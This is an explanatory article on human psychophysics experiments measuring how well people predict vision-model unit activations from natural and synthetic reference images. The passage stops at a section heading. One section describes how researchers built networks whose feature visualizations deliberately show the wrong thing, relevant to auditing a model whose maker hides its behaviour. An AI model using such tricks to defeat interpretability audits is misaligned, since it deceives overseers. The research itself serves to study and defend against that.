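# Human psychophysics experiments on the interpretability of vision model units

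## What do these experiments ask people to do?

Human psychophysics experiments test whether people can predict how a single component of an image-processing neural network will respond to a new image. Participants first look at images that serve as an explanation of the component. They then see two more images and pick the one they think makes the component respond more strongly. The experimenters know the correct answer because they have already run both images through the network. The share of correct answers measures how well people can predict the component's response when given that explanation.

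The experiments belong to interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) built the first one in which people answered questions about the inside of a network instead of its final decision. They ran it in a laboratory with one network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) moved the task online and applied it to nine networks.

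### Units and activations

A vision model receives an image as a grid of pixel values and transforms it in a series of layers. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Every filter produces its own grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, and this grid is a channel (or feature map). Researchers usually treat one channel as one unit. To get a single number for a whole image they average the channel over all its positions. If A(i, j) is the channel's value at row i and column j of a grid with H rows and W columns, then

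a = (1 / HW) · Σ A(i, j)

is the unit's activation for that image. Borowski and colleagues read the values before the network sets negative numbers to zero, so an activation can lie far below zero as well as far above it. The average also discards location: a small patch that matches the filter very well and a faint match across the whole picture can yield the same number. Vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches, have no channels of this kind, and Zimmermann and colleagues took their units there from the feedforward layers, which process each patch position separately.

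Researchers study single units partly out of a habit from neuroscience, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sorted cells in the cat's visual cortex by the patterns that made them fire. They also hope that most units have a meaning a person can state, because one could then, in principle, work out a network's computation from its connections. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, which was trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. It described units that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads whichever way the dog faces. It also traced the connections between units. One car detector combines earlier units for windows in the upper part of its field with units for wheels in the lower part.

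Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a unit with an obvious meaning may matter little to its network. In earlier work, they had trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond to some object classes much more than to others. Reducing selectivity did little harm to the networks' performance, and some performed better. Experiments that test how well people understand units don't measure how much those units matter to the network, so they cannot settle this question.

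### Natural exemplars and feature visualizations

The simplest way to explain a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and show the ones that activate the unit most. These are called natural exemplars. They can be ambiguous because different features often appear together in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers, whose exemplars would mostly show birds. A viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky.

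Feature visualization is an attempt to get around this by making an image from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the recipe on which the later experiments drew. It starts from random noise. The network computes the unit's activation for that noise, and then the gradient, which tells for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the activation. Every pixel moves a small step in the direction that helps, and the procedure begins again with the altered image:

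new image = old image + step size × gradient of a with respect to the image.

This procedure, called gradient ascent, turns the noise into a picture with recognisable texture or parts of objects, after 2,560 steps in their case. Running it on the negative of the activation produces an image that minimises the unit's activation.

On its own, though, the procedure produces images that people can't use, because it finds fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shifted, rescaled and rotated the image by small random amounts before every step, to eliminate patterns that work only in one exact pixel alignment. They also ran the ascent in a coordinate system that separates spatial frequencies and colours, which also reduced the static. The finished picture thus depends on both the network and the corrections people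 chose, which is one reason Borowski and colleagues wanted to test it on human viewers.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that synthetic images show more clearly than photographs what causes a unit to activate. Everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the activation or because a correction allowed it, whereas a photograph also contains plenty that merely accompanies the cause. They grant that photographs offer more variety, since one can look at examples from across the whole range of activations.

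A thought experiment by Ferenc Huszár, which Leavitt and Morcos retell, shows how an optimal image can mislead. Suppose a unit responds to Gaussian noise, which looks like the grey speckle on an untuned television. The most probable noise image is a uniform grey square, because every pixel is then at its average value, and an optimiser may well return that square. But almost no sample of real noise looks like that, so a viewer who saw only the square would get the wrong idea of what the unit responds to.

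### Units that respond to several things

Polysemantic units have no single meaning because they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of image content. The standard example is unit 55 in a middle layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three share some subtle property and concluded that they don't, because the unit's synthetic images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

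One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading them over overlapping directions. In a space with d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with d, and a network could use these extra directions to store features. *Zoom In* reports an apparent case in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that otherwise detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear in the same photograph.

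According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, superposition benefits a network only if few features are active on any one input and the network can tolerate some interference between them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks and found that real networks fit the prediction in some respects. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers, where features are rarer. They said they suspected that superposition occurs in real networks. Superposition may explain some polysemantic units, but it is not the same phenomenon as polysemanticity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

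If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers should study those directions instead of single units. A learned direction is a weighted combination of units, found by a dictionary method, that researchers treat as one feature. The best-known dictionary method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from only a few active directions at a time. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A direction, like a unit, assigns one number to each image, so experimenters can use the same test for both.

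### Why a prediction and not an opinion

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgments depend on what they perceive. Gustav Theodor Fechner founded it in Leipzig in 1860. The experiments on vision models use one of its oldest methods, two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant must choose one of two options and may not answer "I don't know". In a classical experiment, the participant might judge which of two weights is heavier. If the question were "is this weight heavy?", two people who are equally good at judging weight would get different results if one said yes more readily than the other. Asking them to choose between two weights mostly removes that difference, and guessing gives 50% correct. In the experiments on vision models, the right answer depends on the response of a network that the participant never sees, and the reference images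 are the only evidence of how it responds.

Interpretability researchers had long relied on the looser standard of showing a picture and letting readers judge whether it made sense. Leavitt and Morcos argue that an evocative image makes people feel they understand the network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Their main example is saliency maps, heatmaps meant to mark the parts of an image on which a decision depends. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods drew nearly the same map after someone replaced all the network's learned parameters with random ones, and that the maps often resembled the output of an edge detector. The maps looked right because people find edges meaningful. Leavitt and Morcos also cite two experiments in which people used such maps to predict a network's output. The maps helped only weakly in one and not at all in the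 other.

They asked instead for falsifiable hypotheses, and for controlled experiments with human subjects wherever a method claims to inform humans. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to methods that intervene on a network's internals, and finds that these methods meet it more often than older work does, but still not fully.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the form of these experiments. In one of the tests it lists for people without expert knowledge, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. The paper calls this face validity made quantitative, which is accurate because the test counts opinions. Forward simulation is more demanding. Participants get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.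 An attractive explanation that carries no information about the model fails this test, because participants can only guess.

Both designs can involve a forced choice between two things, so they are easy to confuse. In the experiments on units, participants choose between two new images, never two explanations, and the correct answer depends on the network's measured activations.

The images used as explanations must also differ from the images participants make predictions about, because otherwise a participant can succeed by remembering. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, counted three earlier studies of forward simulation that used the same items for both purposes.

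Forward simulation doesn't test whether people know what to change in an image to change the unit's response, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as a separate test. It also doesn't show that the explanation helps anyone with a practical task. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design. They add that they made every choice to help participants do as well as possible, because they wanted something close to an upper bound on how much the images can help.

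### One trial

In each trial, the participant sees two sets of nine reference images for one unit. The images on one side of the screen activate the unit strongly, and those on the other side activate it very weakly, usually pushing its activation far below zero. Depending on the condition, the eighteen images are either all natural exemplars or all feature visualizations.

The two query images appear between the two blocks. They are always photographs, even when the references are synthetic, on the reasoning that people want to understand what networks do with real pictures. One query image produces a very high activation in the unit and the other a very low one. The participant has to pick the image with the high activation.

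Participants are told little about neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strongly activating references were the "favorite images" of a computer program, and asked which query would be another favourite. Zimmermann and colleagues asked only how the queries fit the two sets of references. They did not tell people to attend to colour, shape or anything else, because that might steer them toward one kind of feature.

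The numbers 1, 2 and 3 appear next to each query. Participants click one number to record both their choice of query and their confidence, from "not confident" to "very confident". The software also records the time taken. Participants then receive feedback. In the online version, a frame appears around the correct query, green after a right answer and red after a wrong one.

Participants in the online experiment never saw the same unit twice, so they could use the feedback to learn how the task works but not to do better on a particular unit later. Participants do a few practice trials before the real ones. The real trials are mixed with catch trials, which have an obvious answer, to detect people who have stopped paying attention.

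The feather unit's strong references show a parrot, a duck, a feather boa and so on, and its weak references might show smooth metal objects. If the queries are an owl and a saucepan, almost anyone will answer correctly, including someone who has wrongly concluded that the unit detects birds. Any idea of the unit that separates the two queries is enough to answer correctly, and whether that amounts to understanding is disputed.

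### Which photographs go into a trial

A single pair of queries would be a poor test of a unit, because one photograph may be very easy or very odd. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore made several trials for each unit, each with different images, and needed a rule to keep the trials comparable.

Let t be the number of trials for the unit. The rule ranks the ImageNet training images from highest to lowest activation. The top 9t images become candidates for the strong references, and the next t become the strong queries, one per trial. The rule then splits the candidates by rank into nine groups of t images, and each trial draws one image at random, without replacement, from each group. The same steps, starting from the lowest activation, supply the weak references and weak queries.

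With t = 10, the images at ranks 1 to 90 are the reference candidates, and those at ranks 91 to 100 are the queries. The candidates are split by rank into nine groups of ten, from ranks 1 to 10 up to ranks 81 to 90. A trial uses one image from each group, so it might draw those at ranks 4, 17, 22, 39, 45, 58, 61, 76 and 83, with the image at rank 94 as its strong query. After ten trials, every candidate has appeared once. Without the groups, one trial could by chance get the nine most extreme images and another could get nine from the bottom of the pool, and a difference in the answers might reflect the draw.

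Participants answered ten trials for each unit, and three people answered each trial, which makes 30 responses per unit. The paper's appendix gives the number of trials as 100, but it also reports that the team made only 20 and put some aside for later, so 100 must be a mistake. If the team applied the rule to all 20, the pool was twice as large as in the example, and the queries came from ranks 181 to 200. Either way, the queries were well inside the top 0.1% of more than a million photographs. This is the easy version of the task, and the same study also ran harder versions with less extreme queries.

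Borowski and colleagues had used a similar rule on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. They planned to take 200 images at each end of the ranking, divide them into ten bins of 20, and build 20 batches with one image from every bin, so that different participants would see different photographs. They report that a bug reduced the 200 images to 110. The strong queries came from ranks 91 to 110 and the weak ones from the 20 lowest-ranked images.

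### The interpretability score

The interpretability score of a unit is the share of its trials that participants answered correctly:

score = correct responses / all responses.

A unit's score is the fraction of answers that are correct, so 24 correct answers out of 30 give a score of 0.8. A model's score is the average over its sampled units. In the 2023 study, the experimenters drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, because later layers usually contain more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. Confidence ratings and response times don't count toward the score.

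Scores look better than they are because the scale effectively starts at 50%, the score expected from random guessing. If participants know the answer in some trials and guess at random in the rest, a score of 80% means they know it in 60% of trials and guess correctly in half of the remaining 40%. A unit can also score below 50%, either by chance or because its references consistently lead people to choose the wrong image.

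The score depends on both the unit and the explanation, so the same unit gets one score when it is explained with photographs and another with synthetic images. When a paper calls one model more interpretable than another, it means that people predicted the first model's units better with one particular kind of reference image. This comparison is fair as long as the explanations are equally good for both models. The sampling rule more or less ensures this for photographs, but ensuring it for synthetic images took more work.

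### Making synthetic images comparable across models

Researchers had refined feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, two settings in particular transferred poorly to other networks: how many steps of gradient ascent to run, and how strongly to push the nine images in a set apart.

The push comes from a diversity term. Without it, gradient ascent tends to produce nine versions of the same picture, and for the cat-and-car unit they might all show cats. A participant who then met a car among the queries would have nothing to go on. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert computed, for each synthetic image, a table that records how strongly every pair of channels in the layer responds at the same positions. For channels i and j the entry is

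G(i, j) = Σ (response of i × response of j), summed over all positions.

Two images with similar textures and parts have similar tables. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of all pairs of images in the set, and the optimiser maximises

activation + weight × diversity.

A small weight produces near-duplicate images. A large weight makes the images differ but lowers the activation, and it can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. The best value varied with the model and layer depth, and sometimes between two units in the same layer. Any fixed value would have favoured some models over others.

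Zimmermann and colleagues replaced both settings with procedures. They used adaptive stopping to set the number of steps. The program runs at least 2,500 steps and tracks the size of the gradient, averaged over a long sliding window. The gradient shrinks as the image approaches a peak. The program stops when the average in the latest window is larger than in the window before it, because the gradient is then no longer shrinking.

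For the weight they searched, unit by unit, for the largest value that still leaves the synthetic images at least as activating as the best photograph:

1. Record the highest and lowest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces.
2. Generate images without the diversity term and confirm that they beat the photographs.
3. Try a weight of 1, then 10, then 100, and so on, until the images no longer reach the photographs' level.
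4. Search between the last weight that worked and the one that failed, by halving the interval six times.

If 10 works and 100 fails, the six halvings narrow the interval from 90 to about 1.4. If none of the values in between work, the program uses the last value that did. One batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card, depending mostly on the width of the layer, because the number of entries in the table G is the square of the number of channels.

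The procedure guarantees that every model's synthetic references activate their units at least as strongly as any photograph does, but not that they are equally easy to look at across models. The team could not revisit every other choice in the method, which others had tuned for GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet may have kept some advantage. The team gave up on synthetic images for the study's two vision transformers, which therefore have scores for natural exemplars only. The plain method produced nothing coherent for them, and the one published adaptation seemed to depend on adding large amounts of noise, which the team thought turned it into a random search for activating images.

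## Do synthetic images explain a unit better than real ones?

Borowski and colleagues measured how much synthetic images made by feature visualization help people, using photographs only as a baseline. To their surprise, the photographs helped more. Participants answered 92% of trials correctly with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Supporters of feature visualization had expected the opposite, because a synthetic image is supposed to show what causes a unit to activate without the clutter of a photograph.

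### Two laboratory experiments

Both experiments used channels of InceptionV1 as units. In Experiment I, ten people who already knew convolutional networks completed trials on 45 units under three conditions: synthetic references, natural references, and no references. Each participant saw every unit in all three conditions, with different query photographs each time. The network has nine modules, each with four parallel branches that differ mainly in filter size. The team randomly selected one unit from each branch and hand-picked one more per module that looked easy to interpret.

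Without reference images, participants performed close to chance, so the queries alone didn't give the answer away. Accuracy was 82% (±4) with synthetic references and 92% (±2) with natural ones, where the ranges are two standard errors of the mean across participants. If participants either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic references and 84% with natural ones.

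With photographs, participants also reported high confidence much more often, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster on average. They were paying attention, since they made only two mistakes in 180 catch trials, where one query was a copy of a reference image.

Experiment II had 23 participants, ten experts and 13 lay people. It covered 80 units, none hand-picked, including 20 from Experiment I. With the same arrangement of nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 91% (±3) for natural images and 72% (±4) for synthetic ones.

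The paper treats this as a replication, and the direction of the result did hold. But the gap between natural and synthetic images nearly doubled, because the synthetic score fell by ten points while the natural score hardly changed. The participants and most of the units were different, and either difference could explain the drop. The 82% that later papers tend to quote for synthetic images is therefore the higher of two scores for the same method on the same network.

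### One image or nine

Publications often show a single strongly activating synthetic image for each unit, while others show several, and a few add images that activate the unit weakly. To compare these practices, Experiment II varied whether participants saw one or nine reference images of each kind, and whether they saw weakly activating images at all. Participants did better with natural images than with synthetic ones in all four combinations.

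| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| II | nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| II | one strong | 64% | 73% |

The 64% comes from the paper's results section; its abstract has 65%. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

Going from the poorest arrangement to the richest added 18 points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic images. A likely reason is that seeing several photographs lets the viewer discount whatever varies between them, such as a bird's background.

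When shown only one image, people still did better with a photograph than with a synthetic image. This result is harder to reconcile with the case for feature visualization, because if synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's activation, they should have their greatest advantage over a single cluttered photograph.

Weakly activating references helped too, and interviews after Experiment I suggest how. Some participants said they worked by exclusion, recognising the query that belonged with the weak references and choosing the other. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects to such references for this reason, giving the example of a trial in which anyone can see that the unit is not a corn detector, though it is hard to say what the unit does respond to. However, exclusion can't account for the whole advantage of photographs, because participants also did better with photographs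 when they saw no weak references.

### Layers, experts and hand-picked units

InceptionV1's early layers tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and its later layers to objects and their parts. Participants managed the task for both, and natural images helped them more than synthetic ones in most layers and branches. Only the first and last modules seemed slightly harder than the rest, with either kind of reference image. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work especially well in early layers, where the features are simple. They suspected that the diversity term and the lack of tuning for each layer had made some of the synthetic images worse.

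They had also expected experts to beat lay people. The two groups performed about equally well (p = 0.44), and both did better with photographs. With 23 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. Still, it showed that lay people can do the task, which mattered for later studies because they are much easier to recruit in large numbers.

Experiment I included hand-picked units to address a concern, raised by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte in 2015, that the attractive visualizations in publications are unrepresentative. Accuracy was slightly higher for hand-picked units than for random ones. The difference was not significant for natural (p = 0.59) or synthetic references (p = 0.18) separately, but it was significant when the team analysed both together (p = 0.035). The team concluded that hand-picking makes little difference. That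 seems right for the size of the effect, but all nine hand-picked units came from the same type of branch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of picking from the effect of the branch.

### Easy units, hard units and lucky answers

For some units, all ten participants in Experiment I answered correctly with both synthetic and real reference images. The references for these units showed clear contrasts, such as dogs against humans or round shapes against angular ones.

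The hardest cases show that photographs are not better for every unit. For one unit in a late middle layer, four of ten participants were right with synthetic references and nine of ten with natural ones. For another, in the last module, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit is very little data, and these two are the extremes among 45, so chance probably exaggerates the contrast. The team thought each unit was hard in one condition because the references in that condition were so varied. In other hard cases, the query had something in common with both sets of references. One participant's query was a frog, and the synthetic references showed eyes and limb-like shapes on the weak side, and eyes and earthy colours on the strong side.

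Borowski and colleagues also looked through the successful trials and said they were often surprised that participants had found the right image. "The reasons for this are unclear to us," they wrote. Participants may have picked up on cues that the experimenters overlooked, or some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, but the scores don't show which.

Participants had mixed opinions of the synthetic images. Before the main task, they rated on a slider from −100 to +100 how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of photographs that activate the same unit. The average rating was close to neutral, even though all three units came from the hand-picked group, which should have favoured high ratings. Individual ratings differed widely. Participants in Experiment II rated the images again at the end, and practice had significantly raised the ratings for only one of the three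 units. In the interviews, a few people called the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling about them was more reliable.

### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The queries are photographs from the same end of the same ranking as the natural references. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues say that the question amounts to asking which query is more similar to the strongly activating references. Photographs resemble other photographs in lighting, composition and subject. A synthetic image, with its odd colours and repeated fragments, looks like neither query, so the participant has to interpret it before comparing. One could therefore object that the experiment measures how closely types of image resemble each other and tells us little about how well they explain the unit.

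The paper replies that people mainly want natural inputs explained. It adds that supporters of feature visualization had called its independence from natural images a strength, since this supposedly lets the method capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the extra precision should have helped people predict the unit's responses to photographs, but it didn't.

This reply is convincing about prediction but less convincing about causes. Whatever the reason, photographs are better than synthetic images for predicting how a unit will respond to other ordinary photographs. But whatever accompanies a feature in the reference photographs usually accompanies it in the queries too, so a participant who mistakes the feather unit for a bird detector will still do well. A synthetic image that showed only feathers would explain the unit more accurately, yet participants who saw it might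 score lower.

To test whether people have identified the feature that activates a unit, experimenters need query images in which that feature appears without the things that usually accompany it, or those things appear without the feature. Members of the same team later tried this by hiding parts of photographs.

The synthetic images also produced activations roughly ten times as large as the photographs did. The team tried to remove this difference by stopping the gradient ascent as soon as the activation matched that of natural images. The resulting images looked no more natural, had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. A synthetic image can therefore activate a unit as strongly as the best photographs do before it shows anything a person would recognise.

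### Different paths through the network

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), offers a possible reason why synthetic images mislead people. The researchers tested whether a network processes a synthetic image of a cat, for example, in the same way as photographs of cats. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one labelled class, so they knew what each unit should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each.

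For any two images, they compared the activations across a whole layer using a rank correlation, which is high when the same units are relatively active for both images. They then put the result on a scale with two fixed points:

similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, r_different between photographs of different classes, and r_synthetic between photographs and synthetic images of the same class. The value is 1 if the network processes a synthetic cat and a cat photograph as similarly as two cat photographs, and 0 if it processes them only as similarly as photographs of a cat and an aeroplane.

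The similarity was around 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should have something in common with real cats. A synthetic image can therefore activate the final unit strongly through earlier units that cat photographs barely activate. Someone studying that image is looking at features that play little part when the network processes a photograph of a real cat.

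To test whether any unfamiliar image would give the same result, the team repeated the baselines with photographs from two other datasets, one with none of the classes the network was trained on. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues call this a candidate explanation for the human results, and it has not yet been confirmed. They measured class units in the last layer, whereas participants in the earlier experiments judged channels in the middle of the network. They also didn't check whether the units whose synthetic images differ most from photographs are the ones people find hardest. Photographs pass the test automatically because it measures likeness to photographs, so passing is no evidence that they explain a unit well. In the paper's example of a unit that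 responds to grass, a realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the test but lead viewers to think the unit responds to cows.

Some optimised images take a natural path through the network. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that alters existing photographs to bring out a chosen feature. The altered images correlated more closely with natural images than natural images did with each other. The problem may therefore come from building an image from noise rather than from gradient ascent itself.

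### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which feature visualization fails completely. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, including half-finished ones, with over 99% accuracy. A new unit then copies one of two existing units, depending on the classifier's output. In their example, the new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization of it produces a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

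A second trick, which needs no classifier, exploits the gap in activation between synthetic images and photographs already seen in the human experiments. The team added a computation to each unit that outputs zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. Gradient ascent pushes the activation past that threshold, and from then on the added computation determines what the image looks like. In one layer of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, all 512 units ended up with nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

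Nobody had tampered with the network in the human experiments, so these constructions don't explain the scores. They matter to an auditor who receives a model from someone with a motive to hide something. Photographs could mislead that auditor too, since other researchers have shown how to manipulate which dataset images activate a unit most.

### Why no method can be reliable for every unit

The same paper gives a mathematical argument about what we can infer about a function from its extremes. Let f be the function that maps an image to a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose feature visualization works perfectly and gives the viewer the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with their values, f_min and f_max. The viewer must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

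Someone who ignores the two images and answers (f_min + f_max)/2 will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error if we know only that f is a neural network, that it is piecewise linear, or that it is monotonic.

A simple pair of functions shows why. Let the input be a single number between 0 and 1:

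- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1.
- f₂ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays at 1.

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum at x = 0 and a maximum at x = 1, so a visualization method can return the same two points for each. But f₁(0.5) is 0 and f₂(0.5) is 1, so any prediction of f(0.5) from those two points must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. The points don't even determine whether f(0.5) is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

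A method that shows only what activates a unit most and least can't be reliable for every function in such a broad class. It can be fully guaranteed to work only for extremely simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with one input. The same argument applies to photographs, because two functions can share their ten most activating images and still differ on others. It is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, and it can't explain why photographs did better.

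Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why people could still answer 82% of trials correctly with synthetic images. First, the task was easier than the one in the theorem, because participants chose between two photographs with extreme activations and did not have to predict the response to an arbitrary image. Second, the theorem does not rule out a viewer being right about a particular unit. It proves only that for every function the viewer reads correctly, there is another with the same visualization that the viewer would misread, and that the viewer has no known way to tell in advance which of the two is in the network.

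This removes the contradiction, but it also shows that the theorem implies little about ordinary networks. The awkward functions exist mathematically and are simple enough for a network to learn, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces them. Human experiments are one way to find out. In InceptionV1, people interpreted synthetic images correctly far more often than chance, at least for extreme photographs.

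The theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand, and the team ran a first check. They took 84 InceptionV1 units with interpretability scores from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, started gradient ascent from photographs that already activated each unit strongly, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. A second measure, which covered the whole ascent, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The team calls the evidence preliminary, and it is at most that, because the two measures of simplicity disagree.

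### Newer synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested only one visualization method, from 2017, and said that others might do better. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the comparison on more networks. Other researchers have tried to make synthetic images look more natural. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), hand-made constraints on the image can introduce biases, and methods that steer an image generator with a text prompt lose information about the unit.

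*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates images without maximising the unit's activation. The method collects image patches that activate a unit strongly and records the distribution of activations they produce in earlier layers. It then adjusts a new image until its activations in those layers have a similar distribution. This discourages repeating one pattern across the image, because real images seldom contain such repetition. The method also gives more weight to the earlier activations that contribute to the unit, which should keep the grass behind a bird out of the image generated for a beak detector.

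In a survey of 58 people, the new images got much higher ratings than older synthetic ones. But for units inside the network, participants rated how well each image matched the unit's most activating photographs, which is close to what the method optimises. A second study used an existing forced-choice protocol with 42 participants and nine units inside ResNet-50. Participants were correct in 95% of cases with the new images and 87% with images of the 2017 type. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, a difference of about ten answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 174 participants saw partly hidden photographs, and the visualization method again affected how often they were right.

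So better synthetic images seem possible. But Görgün and colleagues compared theirs only with other synthetic images, not with photographs, the baseline that outperformed the 2017 method.

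## Can people predict what happens when part of an image is hidden?

The experiments of Borowski and colleagues left open whether synthetic images are better than photographs at showing what causes a unit to activate, as supporters of feature visualization claim. Comments from reviewers and audience members led Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues to design a task described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Both query images in the task are the same photograph, with a different part hidden in each.

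If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who has learned this should be able to predict that covering the eye lowers the activation more than covering the ear does. The team used this kind of prediction to test causal understanding, reasoning that knowing a cause means knowing what would change if one interfered with it. They gave people a forced choice between two ready-made changes to an image, rather than asking them what to change, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed.

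### Where the squares go

The network was again InceptionV1. For each trial, the team took a photograph that activates the unit very strongly and covered part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square spans 40% of the image's width and height, so it hides 16% of the area. A program tried every position and recorded the unit's activation each time. If a(p) is the activation with the square at position p, the two query images are

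correct answer: the copy with the square where a(p) is highest

wrong answer: the copy with the square where a(p) is lowest.

The participant therefore has to pick the copy that still shows the part that matters. The two squares can overlap, because the program searches only for the two extremes.

Participants saw nine reference images next to the queries, all strongly activating, so nobody could work by exclusion. The team compared five conditions:

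- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations made with the 2017 method.
- **Natural:** nine photographs.
- **Mixed:** five photographs and four feature visualizations.
- **Blurred:** the nine photographs again, out of focus except for one square, placed where it keeps the activation highest.
- **None:** no reference images.

The experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 323 participants. The two lead authors also did every trial in every condition, as experts. The analysis includes 50 crowd participants per condition, each of whom passed attention checks and saw only one kind of reference. Each answered one trial for each of 18 units, two from each of the network's nine modules. There were ten different photographs per unit and five people per photograph, for a total of 900 crowd answers in each condition.

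Hiding part of a photograph might produce an image so unusual that the network's response to it reveals little about ordinary photographs. To check this, the team compared the network's five most likely classes before and after covering part of each image. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of images. This is reassuring, but the check is lenient because it tests the network's final output rather than the unit's response. References and queries seldom had the same ImageNet label, so participants could not do well just by matching object types.

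### All references help about equally

| Reference images | Crowd accuracy | Expert accuracy | Crowd time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% (±4) | 69% (±5) | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67% (±3) | 73% (±3) | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67% (±3) | 68% (±4) | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66% (±3) | 70% (±4) | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% (±3) | 62% (±3) | 3.9 s |

The ranges are two standard errors. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, one point more than its results section. Among the crowd participants, only the condition without references differed significantly from the others (p < 0.05).

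Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in 20% of trials without reference images and in about 34% with them. So the synthetic images helped people work out what activates the unit, but no more than photographs did. These results don't support the claim that synthetic images are especially good at showing what causes a unit to activate.

Photographs also had no clear advantage over synthetic images, unlike in the earlier task. The change of setting can't explain this, because the team had first repeated the earlier task online, and participants scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. A likely reason is that the two queries now show the same scene, so a general likeness between queries and references no longer favours either answer. This fits the suspicion that photographs owed part of their earlier advantage to such likeness. But differences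 are also harder to detect in the occlusion task. Accuracy ranged only from 60% with no help to 73% for an expert with photographs, and with margins of error of three or four points, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either kind of image.

The most surprising result is for the blurred photographs, where participants scored 66% despite spending longer on them than on any other kind of reference. Only the most important part of each photograph was in focus, so the blurring should have helped a lot if people failed mainly because they couldn't separate the cause from its surroundings. Perhaps the blur made the sharp part harder to interpret, or perhaps people knew roughly what to look for but couldn't tell which square hid more of it.

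Carelessness probably does not explain the low scores. The experts knew the task thoroughly and had seen the query images several times because they completed every condition, yet they scored at most six points higher than the crowd.

### Getting 63% without knowing anything about the unit

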